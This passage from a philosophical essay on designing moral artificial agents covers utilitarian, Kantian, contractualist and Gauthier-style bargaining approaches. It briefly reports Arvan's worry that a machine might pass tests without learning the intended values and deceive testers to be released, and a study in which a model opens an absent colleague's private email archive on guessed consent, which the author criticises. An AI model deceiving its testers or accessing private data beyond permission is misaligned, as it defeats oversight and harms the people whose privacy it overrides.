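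That is probably the right answer in their case, but the formula does not include the probability of a crash. If braking had a 95% chance of killing a family of four in the car behind, it would still pass because they might survive, and the car would have to brake. If every option were certain to kill someone, all of them would violate autonomy, and the car could not use the conditions as stated to choose among them, because they are only necessary conditions.

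### Defecting for a good reason

The prisoner's dilemma exposes another gap. Recall that two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose a player defects because she wants as many points as possible, $C_1(a)$, and because most players cooperate, so that she can expect 5 points by defecting, $C_2(a)$. With $A(a)$ for defecting, her plan must satisfy

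$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\big(C_1(x) \wedge C_2(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C_1(a) \wedge C_2(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

If nearly all the players want points, they can't all defect on the grounds that most of them are cooperating. If everyone adopted her plan, $C_2(a)$ would be false, so her plan fails for the same reason as the theft.

A game theorist would instead defect because defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Let $C_2(a)$ now stand for this reason. If everyone defects, each player gets 1 point and would have got nothing by cooperating alone, so the reason is still true. Everyone can act on it at once, and the plan passes the test. Kim and colleagues require agents to state their reasons as generally as they can, to stop people from gaming the test with details, but this doesn't rule out the plan because the game theorist's reason is already very general.

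The players would all have preferred 3 points to 1. *Homo moralis* gives some weight to that comparison. Kant's further test, whether one could will a world in which everyone acted on the plan, might rule the plan out. The formula includes neither the comparison nor Kant's test.

If points measure welfare, the utility principle rules out the game theorist's defection, because cooperating always raises the players' total. So an agent with all three principles cooperates, but it does so because it counts both players' points equally. An agent with only the generalization test could play like *homo economicus* without violating that test.

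### Impartial machines

If counting everyone's interests does so much of the work, a designer might try to build an agent that does nothing else. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, have considered this. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe an algorithm for act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. For each available act, the machine computes

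$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum_{\text{people}} \text{intensity} \times \text{duration} \times \text{probability}$$

and chooses the act with the highest total. Intensity might run from −2 to 2 and duration might be in days.

Suppose a care robot could play music in a shared lounge for a tenth of a day. One resident would certainly love it, which counts for 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. Three others each have an even chance of being mildly annoyed, which counts for −1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 each, or −0.15 together. The total is 0.05 and silence scores zero, so the robot plays the music.

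Anderson and Anderson think a machine might follow the theory better than a person, because people estimate when they should calculate, favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some of their options. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, report that other writers have gone much further. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint, which few people manage. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, who considers humans genetically disposed to immorality, proposed that they make way for machines that would be a great improvement. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a narrower claim, that military robots would follow the rules of war and would not rape or pillage.

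These claims concern machines that someone could build, and machines are not automatically impartial. The language models that Cheung and colleagues tested in 2025 leaned towards inaction more strongly than people did.

Anderson and Anderson don't think act utilitarianism is the best theory to build into a machine, because it can sacrifice one person's rights for the general good and ignores what people deserve. They prefer the approach of W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that we have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty was stronger, but a machine needs a more definite method. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson tried to get one from experts.

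They used cases in which a patient refuses treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (strong fulfilment) for each of three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, preventing harm and promoting welfare. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, fully understanding that he risks mild complications.

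| | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Simply adding the scores would favour trying again, by 1 to 0. But medical ethicists would accept the refusal, according to Anderson and Anderson, so the duties can't all have the same weight.

From the ethicists' answers to four of the 18 possible combinations of scores, the program learned a rule that answered the other 14 correctly. Under this rule, a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit. Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had stated this rule before. They used it in EthEl, a system that decides when to remind a patient about medication and when a refusal is serious enough to tell a supervisor.

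People can read and criticise the rule, which is hard to do with the millions of numbers inside a neural network. But the program is still imitating humans, in this case a consensus of ethicists. Kim and colleagues object that ethicists often disagree, and that their intuitions differ little from everyone else's. They add that we could only tell whether the experts were reliable by using principles justified in some other way, so we might as well use those principles from the start.

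### Machina economicus

Self-interested rationality is much easier to specify, because the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh other people's interests. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe the aim of AI research as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they call *machina economicus*. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested rationality would itself lead agents to accept moral constraints. Parkes and Wellman focus instead on designing the rules under which such agents interact.

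Economists already know how to make selfish agents behave well in some settings. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to an agent's owner. Bidding $120 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then the agent overpays. Bidding $80 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then the agent loses a painting it could have bought at a profit. So a completely selfish agent does best by bidding what the painting is worth to its owner.

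A rule can also change the prisoner's dilemma. If defecting carries a fine of 3 points, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets −2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Cooperating scores higher in both cases, so *Machina economicus* cooperates.

Parkes and Wellman suggested in 2015 that economic theories of how to design such rules may suit machines better than people, since machines may come closer to the theories' assumptions about rationality. This was a reasonable guess, but the language models of the following decade don't obviously support it. Oh and Demberg found in 2025 that relabelling the options in a moral dilemma could change a model's answer, whereas an ideal agent would ignore the labels. Other programs, such as dedicated bidding software, may fit the assumptions much better.

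A more basic difficulty is that the agent behaves only as well as the rules make it behave. The fine works only if someone can detect defection and collect the money. In the dictator game, nothing stops the agent from keeping all ten dollars, so it keeps them. People constantly deal with one another in situations that no one has designed, and regulating them all would be expensive and oppressive. The rule-makers also have to decide what their rules are for, such as efficiency or an equal division, and they can't settle that by appealing to self-interest. So this version of the view leaves the moral question to the designer of the market instead of the designer of the agent.

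### Who settles the principles

The philosopher Marcus Arvan charges that agents built on rational principles would be inhumane. A separate question is where the principles come from. Anderson and Anderson openly rely on intuition. They reject act utilitarianism because it gives unjust results in particular cases, and they learn their replacement from ethicists' judgements.

Kim and colleagues say they can do without intuition because their principles follow from the logic of reasons. Their derivation of autonomy shows how hard this is. If I interfere with your plans for certain reasons, they argue, I must accept that you could interfere with mine for the same reasons, so I am in effect deciding not to do what I decide to do. But a chess player can agree that her opponent has a reason to take her queen without deciding to lose it. An egoist can likewise accept that everyone has reason to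 pursue their own interests and still defend his own. Ruling him out requires a further premise, that other people's aims give him reasons to act, which doesn't follow from logic alone.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with utility. An agent that accepts that happiness matters whoever has it could maximize the total, or it could make the worst-off person as well off as possible. If one policy gives two people 9 and 2 units of welfare and another gives them 5 each, the first has the higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off person. Kim and colleagues adopt the total as a good enough approximation for many practical purposes, which it may be, but they haven't deduced it.

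Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue against expecting machines to be better moral reasoners than people. "Better" requires a standard, they say, and every account of how we could know the moral truth faces serious objections. Consistency is valuable only if the machine is consistently right. If a machine did discover moral truths that people had missed, we would have to take them on faith. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that an agent without emotions can judge well, and worry that people who delegate their moral decisions will lose the skill of making them. They would rather have engineers build safe machines and stop calling them moral.

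Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* that safety isn't always enough. A triage robot with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first, and a care robot may have to weigh a patient's safety against her right to refuse a pill. People make such decisions despite disagreeing about ethics, and every plausible theory condemns many of the same acts, such as killing for fun. Formosa and Ryan don't think good decisions necessarily require emotions, and they see the loss of human moral skills as a reason to be careful about which decisions we hand over to machines.

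They also deny that "better" requires objective moral truth. A driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, while a self-driving car might have time to weigh the moral considerations. Formosa and Ryan conclude that the car could act morally better. Extra time isn't enough, though, because a car that carefully applies a terrible principle may do worse than a frightened driver. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a loan officer program that never takes bribes is better in that respect than a human officer who does, since people with very different moral theories can agree on it. Such comparisons don't need a complete moral standard, but being better in one respect falls far short of being Gips's moral saint.

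Anderson and Anderson would limit machines to activities where ethicists agree about the right way to behave. This could be restrictive, since the five theoretical roles in Lee and colleagues' 2026 study agreed on only 39% of the dilemmas, although the figure for everyday decisions is surely much higher. The harder problem is that disputed cases arise during undisputed work. Malle's robot nurse might spend months bringing meals before a patient begs it for more morphine. Doing nothing because ethicists disagree would still be a choice, and it would leave the patient in pain.

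Another reply is to give up the search for the correct moral theory. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. A Kantian and a utilitarian could then accept the same rules for a care robot while disagreeing about why those rules are right. This approach also avoids the naturalistic fallacy, because the claim that machines should follow fair and widely acceptable principles is itself normative. But it makes human opinion part of the justification again, whereas Kim and colleagues wanted to use it only as evidence about the facts. Someone must also decide what makes a principle fair and how much reflection is enough, and people disagree about those questions too.

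## The case for a corrected or mixed human morality

Defenders of the corrected-human view think that human morality contains mistakes but is still the best place to start. People know a great deal about living together that nobody has managed to write down as principles, and an agent built from principles alone would lack that knowledge. But to correct human morality, designers need a way to tell which parts of it are wrong. Philosophers have long used one method, and a group of psychologists has recently proposed another.

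### Revising judgements and principles together

The older method is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in 1971. You start with moral judgements about particular cases that you feel sure of, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, you revise whichever you find less convincing and try the result on more cases. You stop when the principles and judgements agree, and start revising again if a new case creates a conflict.

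Suppose a designer is writing a program that divides a group's earnings. She starts with equal shares, but this seems wrong when one member did nearly all the work, so she switches to paying by the hour. Then she notices that a slow worker would earn more than a fast one for the same job, so she switches to paying for work completed. She also feels that her old friends in the group deserve a little extra. She can't find a principle she accepts that would support this, so this time she drops the judgement instead of changing the principle.

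In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) discusses Steve Petersen's proposal to give an artificial agent many simple goals instead of one overriding goal, much as people want survival, comfort and enjoyment. The agent would then work out how to make its goals cohere. Petersen hopes that if these goals were similar enough to human goals, the result would be similar too.

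The trouble is that there are always many ways to make a set of beliefs coherent. Take three claims about the contaminated glass:

1. Silently letting a colleague drink from it is less bad than handing it to him.
2. Two choices with the same intention and the same result are equally bad.
3. The intention and the result are the same in both cases.

These claims can't all be true, but any two can. A utilitarian would give up the judgement about the glass, while many Kantians would give up the principle that only intention and result matter. Both end up with consistent beliefs, so an agent that reasoned this way might lose its omission bias or find a principle to defend it.

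Arvan points out that Hitler argued for his views at length and with some coherence in *Mein Kampf*, and that Adolf Eichmann even cited Kant's categorical imperative in support of obeying him. Rawls would reply that the method should begin only with considered judgements, those people make calmly and without a personal stake. This restriction helps, but it already assumes a view about which human judgements deserve trust, and it could still let in the judgements of a calm fanatic.

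### Rules as cheap agreements

Levine, Chater and colleagues offer a more definite standard in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualists hold that what we owe one another depends on what the people affected would agree to. Ideally, everyone would negotiate each case, but this usually takes too much time and effort. Levine and colleagues propose that much of human moral thinking consists of shortcuts to the agreement people would have reached. The shortcuts are "resource-rational" if they make good use of limited time, information and thought.

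One shortcut is to imagine the negotiation. If you're hungry and your co-worker keeps granola bars in her desk, you can ask yourself whether she would let you have one. Reusing an old agreement takes less effort. People can also agree on something broader than a single case, such as how much weight to give each other's welfare, or a rule like "ask before you borrow". Rules save a lot of effort, but they go wrong in cases nobody considered when adopting them.

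To say what rational bargainers would agree to, Levine and colleagues mostly use a solution that John Nash published in 1950. Let $\Delta u_i(x)$ be how much person $i$ gains from arrangement $x$, compared with having no agreement. The bargainers choose the arrangement with the highest product of gains:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person yields the highest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and has no reason to agree. The product of their gains is highest when each gets five tokens, for gains of $5 and $10. Unlike impartial rationality, maximizing this product doesn't require comparing utility between people. Doubling one person's numbers would double every product, so the same division would still have the highest one.

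This is a theory of how people think, so it can't by itself justify building machines that think the same way. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, add a normative premise, that a fair agreement lets people with different values live together without one side imposing its values on the rest. They want an agent to choose among methods $m$, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, according to

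$$\max_{m \in M} E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method leads to and $C$ is the cost of using it. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile when it should improve the outcome by more than the extra cost. But subtracting the cost brings back the problem of units. Doubling one person's utilities now doubles the product and leaves the cost alone, which can change the method that the agent picks. A designer would therefore have to settle on a common scale after all.

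### A plastic flower and a private email

In one test case, a man called Hank has a neighbour who is on holiday and out of contact. A rich stranger offers Hank a million dollars, today only, to replace one flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. An agent that follows the rule against interfering with other people's property would tell Hank to refuse.

Working out the agreement gives a different answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the neighbour would mind the swap as much as losing $200, and that each man's utility rises in proportion to his money. If Hank pays him $p$ dollars, the product of their gains is

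$$(1{,}000{,}000 - p)(p - 200)$$

which is highest when $p$ is 500,100. Each man is then $499,900 better off. So Hank should swap the flower and give his neighbour about half the money, and the neighbour would presumably be delighted.

People seem to reason somewhat like this. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked participants about someone who can earn a large sum by painting an absent neighbour's house blue. A model of imagined bargaining fitted participants' judgements better than models based on rules or total welfare. In the bargaining model, the painting is permissible if the neighbour gets a large enough share of the money.

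In the flower story, Hank may spend the million however he likes, and the 2025 paper counts "yes" as the correct answer without requiring him to pay his neighbour anything. But if he keeps it all, the neighbour loses a flower, gains nothing and would have no reason to agree. On the theory's own terms, the answer should therefore be "yes, if he shares the money".

Levine and colleagues also wrote 240 stories about AI agents. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, and in the other half it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker. They gave the stories to four language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. When told to follow rules, the models did well on the stories where the rule fitted and badly on the others. When told to simulate a negotiation, they got nearly everything right but wrote much longer answers. When told to choose between the methods,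 their effort and accuracy were both in between.

An answer counted as right if it matched the one Levine and colleagues had derived from mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit. The high scores are good evidence that models can follow this instruction, but not that the answers are morally correct.

In one of the stories, an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project, but the email is in the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away and unreachable. Saving the project would bring the team, including Chloe, $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. DeepSeek's model refused to open the archive when told to follow rules, but opened it when told to simulate a negotiation. Levine and colleagues count opening it as correct.

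Chloe might well agree, but the assistant is guessing at her consent while working for someone who wants the answer to be yes. The prompt also had the model assume that its answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. That is a strange assumption for software, since a company may run thousands of copies that all reason the same way. Employees who knew this might stop keeping anything private at work. Levine and colleagues include the question "what if everybody did that?" among their shortcuts, but the models in this experiment could choose only between rules and case-by-case bargaining. They were also told to bargain in unusual cases with at least moderate stakes, which is often where a wrong guess about consent does the most damage.

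### Arvan's trilemma

Arvan doubts that correcting human morality is safe, but he doesn't think the alternatives are safe either. He distinguishes three types of artificial moral agent. An Inhuman agent learns or carries out moral rules without anything like human understanding of them. A Better-Human agent understands them somewhat as people do, but its designers have removed sources of error such as selfishness and weakness of will. A Human-Like agent has a moral psychology broadly like ours. These types roughly match the rational-principle, corrected-human and imitation views, in that order, but a program that copies human choices without grasping the reasons behind them counts as Inhuman.

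His argument against Inhuman agents starts from Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that satisfies people's preferences about their future lives, learned from their behaviour. Some people's behaviour shows a preference for hurting others, so Russell would have the machine ignore such preferences. The designers then have to specify what counts as suffering. If they define it strictly, as visible distress, the machine might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to her room. If they tell it to minimize total suffering instead, it might decide that people would suffer less as slaves. They could let it learn the difference between justified and unjustified suffering from human feedback, but a machine that behaves well in tests may have learned only how to pass them. A very intelligent one might deceive its testers so that they release it.

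Arvan makes a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a machine that pursues the values people would share after long reflection. There may be no such values, or reflection might lead the machine to a version of utilitarianism that most people would find appalling.

The danger with Better-Human agents is overcorrection. Arvan points out that a zealot who will sacrifice millions for a moral ideal can be as dangerous as a psychopath with no conscience. His main illustration is Thanos, a film villain who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably, and who dismisses objections as selfishness. Ordinary attachment to ourselves and the people we love makes us unfair, but it also makes us recoil from plans like that, so an engineer who removed it as a bias might remove the restraint too. People also disagree about how impartial a good person should be, so an agent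 that one group considered a saint could look monstrous to another.

Human-Like agents would have our faults as well as our restraint. People often act on self-interest when it conflicts with their principles, and an agent with the same weakness and much greater abilities might dominate us. But fitting such an agent with a kill switch, or making it unable to object to its treatment, could amount to slavery. Arvan thinks it would plausibly be conscious and have interests, and would then deserve moral consideration similar to a person's.

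Arvan's New Control Problem is how humans and Human-Like agents can avoid unjustly controlling each other. Following Hume and Rawls, he argues that justice is realistic only between parties with roughly similar powers and needs. Designers could limit the agents' intelligence, but that may wrong the agents if they are persons. Enhancing humans to keep up might start an arms race, and watching everyone closely enough to prevent abuse might itself be unjust. Arvan argues that nobody yet knows how to solve these problems, but he doesn't claim to have proved them insoluble.

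### What carries over to a simple bargaining agent

Arvan writes about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with cognitive abilities like ours or greater. Only some of his worries apply to a program that negotiates used-car prices.

| Type | Worries that apply to a haggling program | Worries that need more |
|---|---|---|
| Inhuman | It applies a badly defined rule literally, or behaves differently outside its tests | Deceiving testers to escape, or enslaving people for their own good, takes broad abilities and long-range planning |
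| Better-Human | Removing one human tendency makes its other behaviour worse | Forcing a moral ideal on a whole society takes great power |
| Human-Like | It repeats human faults, such as favouritism | Domination takes great power, and moral claims take interests and probably consciousness |

The argument about overcorrection is strongest when the agent is simple. If a designer treats an agent's preference for its owner as a bias and removes it, the agent has a reason to pay a seller who is poorer than the owner more than the seller asked, which few owners would want. If the designer decides that refusing low offers in the ultimatum game is spiteful, the agent will accept anything, and people who discover this will offer it almost nothing. However, these failures are easy to find, and the designer can undo them. For simple agents, Arvan's argument is therefore a good reason to make corrections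 one at a time and test each of them, which is a less pessimistic conclusion than his own.

The argument about moral claims hardly applies, because a program fitted to thousands of human offers can bargain like a person without having anything like a person's psychology. The fit alone gives no reason to think that anything matters to the program.

### What makes a change a correction

If the standard for calling a human tendency an error does not depend on human judgement, the corrected-human view looks like the rational-principle view with a more convenient starting point.

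This is largely true of resource-rational contractualism. On this theory, human rules are useful because they approximate what rational bargainers would agree to, and the agreement takes precedence when the two conflict. Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can be combined with limited resources in the same way. For example, if the rule that people should keep their promises approximates a bargain, an agent should break a promise only when both parties would agree to release each other. If the rule approximates the greatest total welfare, the agent should break a promise whenever the gain to one person outweighs the loss to the other. The rule itself doesn't settle which of these exceptions would be a correction.

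The bargain that Levine and colleagues describe is also closer to self-interested rationality than to the impartial or principled kinds. Their bargainers may care about other people, but each agrees only to an arrangement that serves their own interests, and someone with good alternatives can demand more. Suppose two people are dividing ten dollars, and if they fail to agree, the first will get six dollars from elsewhere and the second will get nothing. The product of their gains, $(x - 6)(10 - x)$, is highest when the first person's share, $x$, is eight dollars and the second person gets two. A desperate worker who accepts terrible pay is in a similar position to the second person, and Levine and colleagues grant that many people would see this as wrong even though both sides gain. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds that the theory can't easily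 explain people's moral judgements about animals and future generations, who can't bargain with anyone.

In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest basing the theory on impartial deliberation instead. That could protect people with little bargaining power, but it replaces one standard of rational agreement with another.

Reflective equilibrium is different because any principle can be revised. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two outcomes that bargaining theory treats as rational. In one scenario more than 80% considered the outcome immoral, and in the other a plurality did. A designer who thinks the bargain sets the standard can conclude that most of these people are mistaken. A designer who uses reflective equilibrium has to consider that the theory might be wrong, and may revise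 it. This makes the corrected-human view a distinct third position, but it also means that careful designers can end up with different agents.

Even a designer who accepts an independent standard may have practical reasons to start with human morality. Nobody can check every human norm against a theory before releasing an agent, so most of the agent's behaviour will come from its starting point. An agent that starts with human morality will do roughly what people do wherever its designers have made no correction, while an agent built only from principles may have no guidance in those situations.

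## Whether a rational agent would keep to moral constraints

The bargainers in resource-rational contractualism accept only agreements that serve their own interests, but once the other side has done its part, a self-interested agent seems to have good reason to cheat. If keeping agreements is nevertheless in an agent's own interest, designers of social agents have much less to disagree about, because a *homo economicus* would already behave fairly well.

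In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defends morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists usually identify rationality with pursuing that interest, which makes any constraint on it look irrational. Gauthier's answer starts from situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where players who each directly maximize their own payoff get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

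### Two dispositions

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer maximizes its own payoff at every choice. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and otherwise maximizes its own payoff. It is not an altruist, since it defects against known defectors and would keep all ten dollars in the dictator game, where the stranger has no cooperation to offer in return. It differs from the straightforward maximizer only in passing up chances to cheat people who cooperate with it.

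The argument concerns a single meeting. When the same players meet repeatedly, even a straightforward maximizer may cooperate today so that its partner will cooperate tomorrow, and this requires no moral constraint.

In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel describes how Gauthier weighs two opposing arguments about transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. One argument favours straightforward maximization because, whatever the other player does, an agent that is free to cheat earns at least as much as one that isn't. Gauthier rejects this argument because what the other player does depends on the disposition it sees. When paired with a constrained maximizer, another constrained maximizer gets 3 points, but a straightforward maximizer gets only 1 because its partner sees its disposition and defects.

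### When constraint pays

We often predict one another successfully, so we are at least "translucent", even if not fully transparent. Gauthier's condition specifies how well agents must recognise each other for moral constraint to benefit them.

Let the payoffs be 1 for exploiting someone, $u''$ for mutual cooperation, $u'$ for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Constrained maximizers make up a share $r$ of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, it mistakes the other for a cooperator and is exploited with probability $q$.

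Both types can count on $u'$ as a baseline. A constrained maximizer gains $u''-u'$ when it meets its own type and they recognise each other. It loses the whole of $u'$ when a straightforward maximizer fools it. Its expected payoff is therefore

$$u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)q\,u'$$

A straightforward maximizer gains only when it fools a constrained one, so it can expect

$$u' + rq(1-u')$$

The first is larger than the second when $rp(u''-u')$ exceeds $rq(1-u') + (1-r)q\,u'$. Dividing both sides by $rq(u''-u')$ gives Gauthier's condition:

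$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}$$

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting cheats and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

If $u'$ is 1/3, $u''$ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so $p$ must be more than three times $q$. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.2, constrained maximizers can expect 0.43 and straightforward maximizers 0.40. But if only a tenth of the population are constrained, $p$ must be more than eleven times $q$. With the same $p$ and $q$ as before, constrained maximizers can then expect 0.30 and straightforward maximizers 0.35.

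With these values of $p$ and $q$, constraint benefits an agent only if more than a third of the population already practise it. This is a serious limitation, because in a market full of cheats, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should cheat too. Gauthier's condition does not explain how the first third would become honest.

*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation. The simple version assumes that two constrained maximizers who fail to recognise each other both defect, but in practice one might cooperate while the other defects. Franssen still thinks the argument fails as an account of strategic choice. It may hold only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. For that newcomer, $r$ is fixed, but if everybody chooses a disposition at once, $r$ depends on their choices, and a population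 of cheats can be as stable as a population of cooperators.

That objection matters less for some designers than for Gauthier. A company that releases one haggling program into an existing market really is in the newcomer's position, and it could try to estimate $r$, $p$ and $q$. But Gauthier wanted to justify morality for everyone, and an estimate of local conditions can't do that.

### Agents that read each other

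In *Artificial Morality*, the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson (1992) sides with Gauthier and builds "moral robots", computer programs that compete with amoral ones in a tournament of games including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. He also gives a role to communication and to agents that test and copy one another's principles.

Danielson wrote the agents in Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic. According to Philipps's *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994), each player knows the other's strategy and can therefore predict its move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a program can contain lines that let other programs read and execute it, so an agent can find out what its opponent would do by running the opponent's program.

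This gives the agents complete transparency, but it can prevent them from reaching a decision. If two agents each cooperate only if the other would, the first runs the second to find out, which requires running the first, and so on, and neither ever moves. Other pairs have no possible outcome, such as an agent that copies its opponent's move and one that does the opposite. Danielson wrote an approximation to constrained maximization that cooperates with copies of itself, though it still can't play coherently with every program. Philipps suggests that, as a general default, agents with the same rule cooperate whenever the rule doesn't settle what they should do.

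Four types of agent are enough to show what Danielson found. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and an unconditional defector never does. A conditional cooperator, which is Gauthier's agent, cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator, which Danielson invented, cooperates only with agents that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected.

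When they meet an unconditional cooperator, Gauthier's agent cooperates, while Danielson's sees that the cooperator will cooperate regardless and exploits it. Philipps compares a conditionally cooperative merchant, who always sells at a fair price, with a reciprocally cooperative one, who does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

With the usual points for the prisoner's dilemma, one game against each type, including a copy of itself, gives an agent the following scores.

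| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Both conditional types beat the defector, as Gauthier hoped. The reciprocal cooperator comes first, but only because it can exploit the unconditional cooperators. Without them, the two conditional types tie at 7 points and the defector gets 3.

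The game of Chicken is less encouraging. In Philipps's example, two Dutch farmers have fields behind the same dike, and a storm is coming. Either farmer can save both fields by reinforcing the dike, so each would rather leave the work to the other. But if neither does it, both fields flood, which is the worst result for both. A player whose opponent is certain to defect should therefore give in and do the work, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that player should defect as well.

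An agent can therefore do well in Chicken by threatening people. Philipps points out that the successful type is a bully, who gives way to tough opponents and is tough with anyone who will give way. In the prisoner's dilemma the same rule would be irrational, since it means cooperating with defectors. Many everyday encounters are more like Chicken, such as when two cars reach a junction together. A self-driving car that always gave way would be safe, but drivers who knew this could push in front of it every time. Philipps concludes that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in situations like Chicken than in those like the prisoner's dilemma.

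### The moral monster

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a moral monster because it preys on the most trusting agents. Danielson defended it on evolutionary grounds, arguing that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and that straightforward maximizers live off unconditional cooperators. In the table, the defector earns 5 points from the unconditional cooperator and only 1 from anyone else. By this argument, a society of reciprocal cooperators would drive out both the trusting agents and the defectors that depend on them.

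Gauthier compared this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps objects that one could argue in the same way for getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. I think he is right about the reciprocal cooperator, because its success doesn't morally justify what it does to unconditional cooperators. But his example doesn't apply to Gauthier's agent, which treats unconditional cooperators well and still beats the defector.

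It also isn't clear that the reciprocal cooperator is the more rational of the two. Philipps notes that someone could always design a further agent that responds to it. Suppose two enforcers join the four types, and behave like Gauthier's agent except that they refuse to cooperate with reciprocal cooperators. Conditional cooperators now score 16 and reciprocal cooperators only 14. The enforcers also score 14 because they lose points by refusing, so they might die out without support from others. Philipps makes a similar point about rules meant to suppress other rules.

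The ranking therefore depends on which rules enter the tournament. Philipps counts the possible entrants by level. Two rules simply cooperate or defect, four respond to those moves, 16 respond to the four, and 65,536 respond to the 16. No tournament can include every possible rule, and a designer could probably choose the entrants so that a particular rule won.

Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, discusses an account by Sethi and Somanathan in which a wide variety of reciprocal strategies survive selection. In his encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, Danielson writes that in his 1992 book he expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, but that later work lowered those expectations. Theorists now try to choose among many strategies, each of which is rational to follow if enough others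 do.

### Choosing a disposition and acting on it

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two claims. The first is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards similar agents because having it benefits you. The second is that once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier needs both claims, but many critics accept the first and deny the second.

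Suppose you could deter burglars by being disposed to burn down your own house rather than let them keep it. If burglars could see this disposition, they would stay away, and you might gain a lot by having it. But if someone broke in anyway, burning the house down would only make things worse, because the benefit came from having the disposition and not from acting on it.

Cooperation has the same structure. Your partner cooperates because she can see that you intend to, but when your turn comes, you would earn more by changing your mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either player should expect the other to act on an intention they would benefit from ignoring. If neither expects it, the intention is useless as a signal. Gauthier's defenders can reply that an agent who reconsiders every commitment will get fewer offers of cooperation, so a theory of rationality that requires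 constant reconsideration is self-defeating. That may be a good reason to want to be a different kind of agent, but it doesn't show that the cooperative act itself maximizes anything. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing his contract in terms of constrained maximization.

The objection is weaker when the question is what kind of agent to build. Danielson treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, so the player never later decides whether to follow it. A designer could choose a constrained maximizer purely for profit, and the program would then cooperate because it was built to.

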